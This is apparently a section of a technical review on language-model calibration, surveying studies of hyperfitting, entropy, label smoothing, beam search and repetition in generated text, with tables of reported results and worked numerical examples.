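A small experiment with images gave similar results. ImageGPT generates a picture as a sequence of visual tokens, and under greedy decoding it tends to fill the picture with repeated patterns. After hyperfitting on 2,000 images, it produced more recognisable objects. Carlsson and colleagues take this as strong evidence that loops do not come from repetition in human language. But image training data is repetitive too, because neighbouring parts of a photograph often look alike.

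### Why the top-ranked token might improve

Carlsson and colleagues point out that lower entropy cannot explain the better greedy text, because entropy can fall without changing which token ranks first. They suggest that training to a very low loss teaches a model to rank a suitable token first, and call this "top-rank encouragement".

If the correct token has a probability of 0.3, an unsuitable token can have 0.4, and greedy decoding will pick the unsuitable one. If the correct token has more than 0.5, no other token can have a higher probability. Pretraining often leaves the correct token below 0.5, whereas hyperfitting raises it above 0.5 at almost every position in the training passages. This guarantees good top choices only in those passages, and why the improvement should carry over to new text is still an open question.

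### Comparing models with equal entropy

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, tested whether hyperfitting does anything that a lower temperature would not. They trained TinyLlama for 260 passes over 2,000 texts. The model grew more confident during training, but its accuracy, measured as the share of held-out tokens it ranked first, stayed fairly stable. They then lowered the original model's temperature, to 0.59 on average, so that its entropy matched the hyperfitted model's. The table compares 30 texts of 256 tokens from each model.

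| Measure | Original | Original, entropy matched | Hyperfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.08 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.684 |
| Repeated two-token runs | 59% | 60% | 14% |
| Same top choice as the original | 100% | 99.7% | 57% |

Li and colleagues present the gap between the last two columns as evidence against the temperature explanation. But temperature cannot change greedy output, so the matched model was certain to fail, and this control adds nothing to the comparison between the hyperfitted model and the original. The small differences between the first two columns probably come from rounding, which can change which of two almost tied tokens is chosen.

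Sampling from both models would have been a real test, and the human study by Carlsson and colleagues comes closer to one. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama had a type-token ratio of 0.57 with top-p sampling at a temperature of 0.7, compared with 0.35 under greedy decoding and 0.63 for the hyperfitted model. So a moderately sharpened original can produce text almost as varied as the hyperfitted model's if it doesn't always pick the top token.

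The TinyLlama result still shows that a model with very low entropy can repeat itself much less than a model with higher entropy. The improvement must come from the 43% of top choices that changed. The sample is only thirty texts, but the difference in type-token ratio is more than ten times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The results for another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, allow a more informative comparison. Li and colleagues trained it to a very low loss in three ways: updating every parameter, using LoRA in all layers, and using LoRA in only the last five layers. LoRA freezes the network and trains small matrices added to it.

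| Training | Entropy | Repeated two-token runs | Top choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 66% | – |
| All parameters | 1.23 | 65% | 46% |
| LoRA, all layers | 1.22 | 25% | 53% |
| LoRA, last five layers | 1.22 | 21% | 54% |

The three trained models have nearly the same entropy, but one repeats itself about three times as much as the others. Unlike the temperature control, this comparison could have come out differently, because each training run could have changed the ranking.

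It also includes a case in which hyperfitting failed. Updating every parameter raised Qwen's type-token ratio from 0.32 to 0.43 but left the share of repeated two-token runs almost unchanged. The same procedure cut that share from 66% to 24% on LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 70% to 24% on Gemma-2-2B. Changing many top choices is evidently not enough to stop repetition, because it matters which tokens move up.

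### Where the new top choices come from

Li and colleagues call their explanation "rank reordering". For example, after "So long and thanks for", hyperfitting could move "your" from the third most likely next word to the most likely, with a probability of 0.9.

They checked how the original TinyLlama had ranked 256 tokens chosen by the hyperfitted version. The original had ranked 61% of them first and 26% between second and tenth. The remaining 13%, about 33 tokens, had ranked lower, some below 200th. In a separate test on human-written text, only a small fraction of the tokens promoted from below tenth place avoided a repetition. Most of this reordering must therefore have done something else, even if it also reduced repetition.

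A hyperfitted model might simply favour certain words everywhere. To test this, Li and colleagues found the 500 tokens that had gained most in rank on average and raised their logits in the original model at every step, by a fraction of their average gain. This didn't help. At half the average gain, repeated two-token runs rose from 59% to 71%. They conclude that the reordering of tokens depends on the context. But the experiment rules out only a simple version of the first explanation, because it raised some words without lowering others and never applied the full gain.

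They also compared the two versions of TinyLlama layer by layer. The early layers had changed little. In the last of the 22 layers, the distance between the two models' internal activity jumped from 22 to 82, and the hyperfitted model's activity was spread over more directions. The measure of spread is the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one direction. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 10 if ten directions share it equally. Hyperfitting raised it by about 81 in TinyLlama's last layer, and by 18 to 36 in the last layers of the other three models. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra spread helps the model to separate rare tokens from one another, but the measurement shows only that the two changes occurred together.

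The LoRA experiments are better evidence for the importance of the last layers. Training only the last five layers reduced the share of repeated two-token runs in all four models. The share fell to 22% in LLaMA-3.2-3B and 24% in Gemma-2-2B, about as low as when the whole network was hyperfitted. In TinyLlama it fell only to 35%, compared with 14% when the whole network was hyperfitted. Changes near the output are therefore enough to produce much of the effect. Training five early layers instead would show whether the last ones matter more, since any change that reorders the tokens has to reach the output.

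### What the variety scores miss

Li and colleagues also report MAUVE scores for LLaMA-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, because varied text can still be nonsense. Hyperfitted models with greedy decoding scored between 0.82 and 0.91, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for the original models with min-p sampling. GUARD, a decoding method that adapts to the model's uncertainty, had the highest type-token ratio (about 0.80) but a MAUVE score of only about 0.5.

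Hyperfitted models can show the same mismatch. On one set of stories, LLaMA-3.2-3B had a type-token ratio of 0.65 and a MAUVE score of 0.27. On another set, it had a slightly lower ratio, 0.61, but a MAUVE score of 0.91.

Fluent text can also be false. Carlsson and colleagues print a continuation by the hyperfitted 8-billion-parameter Llama that gives a detailed history of the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution. In this history, the last state ratified the amendment in December 1805 to correct a "three-fifths rule". The states actually ratified it in 1804, and it made electors vote separately for president and vice president. The original model's continuation described that change correctly but contained other errors. One example can't show that hyperfitting makes errors more common, and the raters judged which text they preferred, not whether it was true.

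The evidence that hyperfitted models lose some knowledge is firmer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, hyperfitting lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score from 66.6% to 60.2% and DeepSeek's from 49.4% to 48.4%. Llama's accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive fell from 85% to 39% when the prompt contained no examples, but stayed at 90% when it contained some.

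### Less variety between answers

Greedy decoding produces one text per prompt, so these experiments don't test how much the answers vary when a user repeats a question. Carlsson and colleagues warn that even sampling from a hyperfitted model may give nearly the same text each time.

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, measured this loss of variety in a milder case. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples and compared the model after three and ten passes. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%, but perplexity on the test solutions was 4.5 times as high after ten passes. The model's answers to the same question were also more alike, and their measure of distinct n-grams, adjusted for length, fell from 47.7 to 37.7.

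With three or more attempts per problem, the model trained for ten passes was less likely to solve it at least once. When a second model picked the best of several answers, the longer-trained model still did worse at every temperature from 1 to 2. Its average accuracy on six other mathematics tests was 58.1%, compared with 60.2% after three passes.

Ruan and colleagues then repeated the training with a loss of the same form as the focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. After ten passes, perplexity was less than half that with the usual loss, and average accuracy on the six other tests was 60.9%. Repeated attempts also became more useful, instead of less useful, with further training. This suggests that excessive confidence in the training solutions caused at least part of the damage.

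Overfitting does not always reduce the number of problems a model can solve in repeated attempts. In the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues, entropy on held-out solutions fell as the number of passes rose, yet Olmo3-7B solved 74% of problems at least once after 32 passes over a small set, compared with 40% after one pass over a large one. The single-pass model often failed to finish its answers, which left more room for improvement. Worked solutions with wrong final answers were about as useful for training as correct ones, which suggests that the model was learning to finish its answers. But too many passes can reduce accuracy. The average accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 29% after eight passes to 12% after 128.

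### Which versions of the argument survive

Entropy alone does not determine whether a model repeats itself. The Qwen models had equal entropy but very different amounts of repetition, and the hyperfitted Llama was more over-confident and less repetitive than the original. So the general claim that over-confidence makes greedy text loop is wrong.

Pretrained models may still be over-confident in a narrower sense, giving too much probability to particular tokens, such as recent or common words, and ranking them first where they don't belong. Hyperfitting could work by correcting some of these rankings while making the model over-confident in its new choices. But the experiments don't show that the original probabilities were too high, because a calibrated model can also rank a repeated word first.

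These results also do not contradict the claim that sharp distributions prolong a loop under sampling, since the hyperfitted models used greedy decoding. The mathematics experiments support the concern behind much of the recent work on fine-tuning, that an over-confident model gives nearly the same answer each time, even if the text within each answer does not repeat.

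## Measurements of calibration and what they say about text quality

The hyperfitted models were badly calibrated, yet their greedy text improved. To find out whether better calibration normally goes with better text, we need to separate three measurements that researchers all call calibration:

- Token calibration on human text compares a model's confidence in its next-token predictions with how often they match what a person wrote.
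- Token calibration on generated text makes the same comparison while the model continues its own writing. No person wrote the next token there, so researchers need another way to judge whether it is correct.
- Entropy calibration compares a model's average entropy over whole texts that it generates with its log loss on human texts.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Label smoothing, temperature and translation

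Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, measured token calibration on human text for an English-to-German translation model. The model trained with the usual loss was over-confident, with an expected calibration error of 0.056. Label smoothing of 0.1 lowered the error to 0.019. Raising the original model's temperature to 1.13 instead, without retraining, lowered it to 0.018.

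A higher temperature and label smoothing calibrated the model about equally well. Under beam search, the higher temperature raised BLEU slightly, and label smoothing raised it more. Temperature changes only the sharpness of the distributions, so its slight gain is causal evidence that less confident predictions help beam search. The rest of label smoothing's gain must come from something else it changes, such as the ranking of the tokens.

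Label smoothing also made the log loss on human translations worse than training with the usual loss did, at every temperature that Müller and colleagues tried. A model can have a low calibration error and a high log loss because their calibration error depends only on the top prediction. Suppose two models give their top token a probability of 0.7 and are right 70% of the time. One divides the remaining 0.3 equally between two alternatives, one of which is correct whenever the top token is wrong. The other spreads the 0.3 evenly over 50,000 tokens. Both have a calibration error of zero, but when the top token is wrong, the first model's loss is 1.9 and the second's is 12.

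The probabilities of the alternatives also matter when another network learns from them. On handwritten digits, a network trained with label smoothing made fewer errors than one trained with dropout instead (0.59% against 0.67%). But a small network that learned from the smoothed network made more errors than one that learned from the dropout network (0.91% against 0.74%). Müller and colleagues explain that smoothing pushes all wrong answers towards the same probability, which erases information about which of them resemble the right one.

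Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, measured the calibration of six publicly available translation models on human text. The models' weighted calibration error, which covers the probability of every token and not only the most probable one, ranged from 2.9 to 9.8 percentage points. Five of the six models were over-confident. For example, when the English-to-Vietnamese model's average confidence was 98%, it was right only 82% of the time. The sixth, trained with label smoothing, was slightly under-confident.

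In two of the over-confident models, they also found too much probability on the top tokens and too little on the improbable ones. Jiang and de Rijke suspected the same fault in chatbots, but this finding is better evidence than their plots because it is based on comparing the probabilities with what people wrote.

The worst-calibrated token was the marker that ends a sentence. When one English-to-German model gave this marker a probability of 90 to 95%, the marker was correct only 60% of the time. Such a model scores unfinished translations too highly, and a search with a wider beam finds more of them. Kumar and Sarawagi argue that miscalibration can explain why translations often get worse as the beam gets wider.

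In their worked example, the model is underconfident. The correct translation is "That's awesome". The model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, but the right values are 0.7 and 0.3. After "That's", "awesome" has a probability of 0.6, and after "It's", "ok" has 0.91. Beam search with a width of two therefore picks "It's ok", by 0.364 to 0.360. With the right probabilities, "That's awesome" would win by 0.42 to 0.27. Greedy decoding finds the correct translation in both cases. So calibration can help beam search by sharpening a distribution as well as by flattening it.

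Kumar and Sarawagi then recalibrated trained models with a temperature that varies from token to token, depending on the token's probability, how widely the model spreads its attention, and how much of the source sentence it has already attended to. This raised BLEU by up to 0.4 points and reduced the damage from wide beams. Better calibration may not explain the whole gain, because the method also makes the model less likely to end a sentence before it has covered the source, and this information about coverage can change which token ranks first.

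### Confidence in a model's own translations

A model that is well calibrated on human text can be poorly calibrated on its own output. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, tested an English-to-German model trained with label smoothing. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 1.39 percentage points when it predicted human translations and 15.83 points when it continued its own.

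To judge the model's own tokens, a program compared each translation with a human one and found the smallest set of edits that would turn the model's version into the human's. Tokens that needed no edit counted as correct. Even a perfect model can look over-confident on this test. Suppose half of all translators write "Thanks a lot" and half write "Thank you very much". Once a perfect model has written "Thank", it gives "you" a probability of 100%. But only half of the human translations contain "you", so the model seems over-confident by 50 points on that token. An unknown part of the 15.83 points therefore comes from legitimate differences in wording.

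The table shows how label smoothing and dropout affected calibration on generated text, and how BLEU changed with the width of the beam.

| Training | Calibration error, beam of 10 | BLEU, beam of 10 | BLEU, beam of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25.5 | 23.0 | 22.9 |
| Label smoothing | 15.0 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| Dropout | 20.8 | 27.5 | 26.9 |
| Both | 14.3 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Dropout with graduated smoothing | 5.1 | 27.8 | 28.1 |

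Calibration and translation quality can change independently. Wang and colleagues' graduated smoothing sets the smoothing to 0.3 for tokens that an earlier model predicted with more than 70% confidence, to zero for those below 30%, and to 0.1 for the rest. It removed almost two thirds of the remaining calibration error but added only 0.1 BLEU points with the narrower beam. A model trained with dropout alone was worse calibrated than one trained with smoothing alone, but its translations scored three points higher. Enlarging the network raised BLEU by about one point but made calibration slightly worse.

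The link between calibration and text quality is clearer for wide beams. When the beam grew from 10 to 100, the models trained without label smoothing lost BLEU points, while those trained with it did not. The models trained with graduated label smoothing gained 0.3 points. This fits the finding that over-confidence interferes with beam search.

Two further results count against parts of the original argument. Jiang and colleagues claimed that models become over-confident about frequent words in particular, but in the Chinese-to-English translations the 3,000 most frequent tokens made up 87.6% of the output and only 77.3% of the over-confident predictions. Over-confidence was also no more common at the end of a sentence than at the beginning, although the snowball effect should make it grow. But translations are short and constrained by the source sentence, so longer free text could behave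 differently.

Wang and colleagues also found that over-confident tokens tended to be wrong or superfluous words, while under-confident tokens were more often associated with omissions. A repeated phrase would count as superfluous, so this is their most relevant finding on repetition. It is a correlation, and part of it follows from their definitions, because they call a group of tokens over-confident when it contains more errors than its confidence implies.

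*Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) found that label smoothing slightly improved the calibration and BLEU scores of single translation models. Combining several smoothed models made calibration worse than for a single model, and adding more models made it worse still. The researchers suggest that the combination over-corrects because each model has already learned to be less confident.

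Most of the evidence for large language models comes from multiple-choice tests, such as those in Huang and colleagues' label-smoothing experiments. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* used such tests and found that instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests and answers) made models over-confident even in languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

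### Entropy calibration

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed a measure that needs no judgement of individual tokens. If q(Y) is the probability that a model gives to a whole text Y, the model is entropy-calibrated when

average of −log q(Y) over its own texts = average of −log q(Y) over human texts.

The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its log loss. Researchers usually divide both by the number of tokens.

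The calibrated toy model for "So long and thanks for" has an entropy and a log loss of 1.21. The over-confident one has an entropy of 0.95 and a log loss of 1.32, so its entropy is 0.37 too low. At a temperature of 2, the calibrated model's entropy rises to 1.34 and its log loss to 1.25, so its entropy is 0.08 too high (before rounding). A model that gives all four words equal probability also passes the test, with both values at 1.39, because the test measures whether a model's uncertainty matches its log loss, not how well it predicts the next word.

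In longer texts, the left side also depends on what the model has already written. Braverman and colleagues reported the exponential of each quantity, which can be read as a number of equally likely next words. For GPT-2, this number was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own text. For three other models, it was between 23% and 66% higher on their own text than on human text. The gap widened as the texts grew longer.

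Small errors per token can produce large differences of this kind. Suppose a model predicts human text perfectly, except that at each token it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to random words for the rest of the text. This adds only about 0.001 to its log loss per token. But after 1,000 tokens, 63% of its texts have switched, and on average 37% of the tokens come after a switch. If human text has an entropy of 3 per token and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the model's average entropy is 5.9. Braverman and colleagues use an example like this to show that a low log loss does not guarantee good long texts.

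They also proved that a single adjustment can restore entropy calibration. It raises the probability of every whole text to the same power and rescales the results to sum to 1:

q_α(Y) ∝ q(Y)^(1 + α).

The best α minimizes log loss on human text. At this α, human texts and the adjusted model's texts have the same average log-probability, so the entropy equals the log loss. Choosing α this way cannot raise the log loss, because α = 0 would leave the model unchanged.

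This differs from ordinary temperature, which rescales the probabilities at each step separately. Rescaling the probabilities of whole texts would require summing over every possible text, and there are too many for that to be feasible. Braverman and colleagues therefore tested a shortcut that looks one token ahead and makes a token less likely if it leads to an uncertain next step. In a small network, this lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points.

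### Base models are too uncertain about their own text

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on modern models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems, along with the prompt or problem where there was one. Each model then continued the text by plain sampling for up to 1,024 tokens.

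The pretrained models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from the beginning of the text to the end. Their entropy on their own text rose above that loss, and the gap widened as the text got longer. By this measure the models were under-confident, the opposite of what the over-confidence argument assumes.

Larger models were only slightly better. Cao and colleagues describe the error as proportional to the model's size raised to a power. For ordinary text, the power was around 0 in the older model families and −0.13 in the newer ones. At −0.13, a model ten times as large has 26% less error. For program code in the newer families, the power was about −0.35, so a model ten times as large has 55% less error.

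To explain the difference, they imagine a model that counts the tokens in its training text and samples from them. If it generates a token it saw only once, it derails, and its entropy stays higher from then on. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing at each token, about 10% of texts have derailed after 1,000 tokens. If derailing adds 5 to the entropy, the average entropy at that point is about 0.5 too high.

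More training data makes such tokens rarer, but new rare tokens keep turning up. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^a. With m training tokens, the chance of generating a token seen only once is proportional to

m^(1/a − 1).

Ten times as much data cuts the chance by more than half for code, where a is about 1.5, but by only a fifth for the stories, where a is 1.11. The predicted powers are close to the measured ones, although Cao and colleagues note that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

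These findings can be compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, whose translation models looked over-confident on their own text, because a model can be over-confident even when its distribution is very spread out. For example, a model that has derailed might give its best guess a probability of only 0.2 when that guess is right just 5% of the time. The decoding methods also differed. The translation study used beam search, which selects probable tokens, whereas plain sampling sometimes selects the improbable ones that derail a text.

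### Low entropy and repetition

Cao and colleagues also sorted excerpts of generated text by entropy and calculated their MAUVE scores. The scores were lower when the entropy was very low or very high. The low-entropy excerpts they print from Qwen2.5-14B are repetitive or copy the training data. One lists tropical storms, and another, with an entropy of 0.07, reproduces an article about an episode of *The Office*. The high-entropy excerpts range from confused prose to strings of random characters.

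This is a correlation, and repetition may cause the low entropy rather than the reverse. Low entropy also need not mean over-confidence, since a model reciting a memorised article is almost certain of each next word and is usually right.

An average over many texts can also hide both kinds of failure. Suppose a model's log loss on human text is 3.0 per token. If 10% of its own texts are loops with an entropy of 0.3 per token and the other 90% have an entropy of 3.3, its average entropy is also 3.0, and the model would pass the test for entropy calibration.

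An experiment to show that miscalibration causes loops would have to change a model's calibration without changing its ranking of tokens, then count the loops in sampled text. The temperature results for GPT-2 come close to such an experiment, and they do not support the over-confidence argument. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 brought the perplexity of GPT-2's text closer to that of human text, but slightly more passages ended in a loop. Loops were rare at both temperatures.

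### Calibrating without losing variety

Lowering the temperature brings a pretrained model's entropy down to its log loss, but it also raises the log loss. Cao and colleagues treat log loss on human text as a measure of diversity, because a model gets a low loss only by giving some probability to everything that people write. The temperature that made entropy and log loss equal was similar for small and large models. Truncated sampling involves a similar trade-off, since it removes the unlikely words that derail texts along with the unusual ones that people sometimes use.

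Instruction tuning generally had the same two effects. In Qwen2.5 it lowered the entropy of larger models more, and the largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little. Chat models can therefore be over-confident by this measure even though their base models were under-confident. In Llama 3, however, instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error, which Cao and colleagues suspect is due to a fault in how the software splits text into tokens. The test also requires chat models to continue articles and stories, which developers don't tune them for, so some of the rise in log loss may reflect the change of task.

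Cao and colleagues then proved that a model need not give up log loss to become entropy-calibrated, under one assumption. Their method changes the probability q(y) of each candidate token at step t to a value proportional to

q(y)^(1 + α_t) · exp(−α_t F(y)),

where F(y) is the predicted total entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses y. With a positive α_t, the first factor sharpens the distribution like a lower temperature. The second penalises tokens that are likely to derail the text. A rare surname that leads back to ordinary prose keeps more of its probability than a rare token that leads to nonsense.

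The method works backwards from the last token, choosing at each position the α_t that gives the lowest log loss on human text. Setting α_t to zero would leave the model unchanged, so the log loss cannot rise. At the minimum, replacing the human token at that position with one from the adjusted model leaves the expected value of −log q for the whole text almost unchanged, where q is now the adjusted model. Doing this at every position turns a human text into a model text, so the adjusted model's log loss on human text and its entropy must be almost equal.

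The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict F(y) accurately. If that model's average error is δ, the calibration error per token is at most about 2δ. The method as described requires far too much computation to be practical, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. For 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 50 million predictors. The proof shows that the trade-off is avoidable in principle, and methods such as EPIC, which looks a few tokens ahead, can be seen as rough approximations of this method.

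### Training models to produce random answers

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, call a model calibrated if its answers follow the distribution that the user asked for. They trained for this directly by fine-tuning 12 chat models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for a single random number from a named mathematical distribution.

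One version of the training teaches the model to match the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the request is for a whole number from 1 to 12, all equally likely, and each digit is a token. Four of the twelve numbers start with "1", so the target for "1" as the first token is one third, and the target for each digit from 2 to 9 is one twelfth. After "1", the model should stop or continue with "0", "1" or "2", each with a probability of a quarter. The other version draws numbers from the distribution and trains the model on them with the usual cross-entropy loss.

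Both versions worked about equally well. On types of distribution absent from training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. The second version's success supports the finding of Skobelev and colleagues that the usual loss preserves variety when the training examples contain it.

The effect carried over to ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues asked the models for things such as a random city, animal or food, and ran each prompt 100 times. They also used NoveltyBench, which collects ten answers to each prompt, groups those that are essentially the same and gives credit for quality only to the first answer in each group. The table shows four of the models before and after the version with exact target probabilities. The last pair of columns combines five short tests of general ability.

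| Model | Different random answers, before | After | NoveltyBench, before | After | General tests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10.9% | 49.1% | 3.39 | 4.10 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.8% | 40.1% | 2.27 | 2.86 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% | 18.8% | 3.39 | 3.13 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.2% | 73.0% | 3.79 | 2.18 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

NoveltyBench scores improved in eight of the 12 models. GPT-OSS-20B gave more varied but worse answers, and both Llama models' answers became less varied on the random requests. The clearest drawback was in arithmetic, where GSM8K scores fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning made the models less likely to work problems out.

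This is causal evidence that training can make a model's answers differ more from one another. It does not show that the models had been over-confident about text in general. With exact target probabilities, perplexity on human text stayed the same or improved in 11 of the 12 models, so the training did not just flatten every distribution. Changing the temperature of the original models could not reproduce the result, because no single temperature gave both valid numbers and the right distribution. The experiments also measure variety between answers, not the repetition within a single answer that makes a loop.

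### The probability of an answer and the chance that it is right

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to treating a model's probability of giving an answer as its degree of belief that the answer is true. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a user asks for a prediction of the next toss. The best prediction is always "heads", so an ideal predictor says it with probability 1. It is right 70% of the time, so it would measure as over-confident by 30 points on a calibration test. A model that said "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time would pass the test but would be right on only 58% of tosses.

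Wagner and Abend therefore call much of the reported over-confidence of chat models a "category error". The same reasoning applies to beliefs that vary between people. If a tenth of the population thinks the Earth is flat, a model that matches their answers will tell one user in ten that it is flat. Wagner and Abend prefer a model that always gives the best-supported answer and states its uncertainty in words.

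This objection affects calibration studies of chat models more than those of base models. A base model continuing a story is supposed to match the frequencies in human writing, so comparing its entropy with its log loss still makes sense. When a chat model answers a factual question, high probability on one answer can be intended, and we cannot tell from the multiple-choice results alone whether the model misjudges its chance of being right.

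Wagner and Abend add that fine-tuning may reduce variety because it turns requests into prediction tasks, for which giving the same answer each time can be optimal. This explanation is reasonable for a question with one best answer, but it does not justify suggesting the same name to everyone who asks for a random one, because no name is more correct than the others.

For random choices, they suggest that the model report the whole distribution and leave the draw to something else. They acknowledge that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, and that a list of options soon becomes too long for tasks such as writing stories. Baldelli and colleagues train models to make the draw themselves because nobody can list the valid answers to many such requests in advance.
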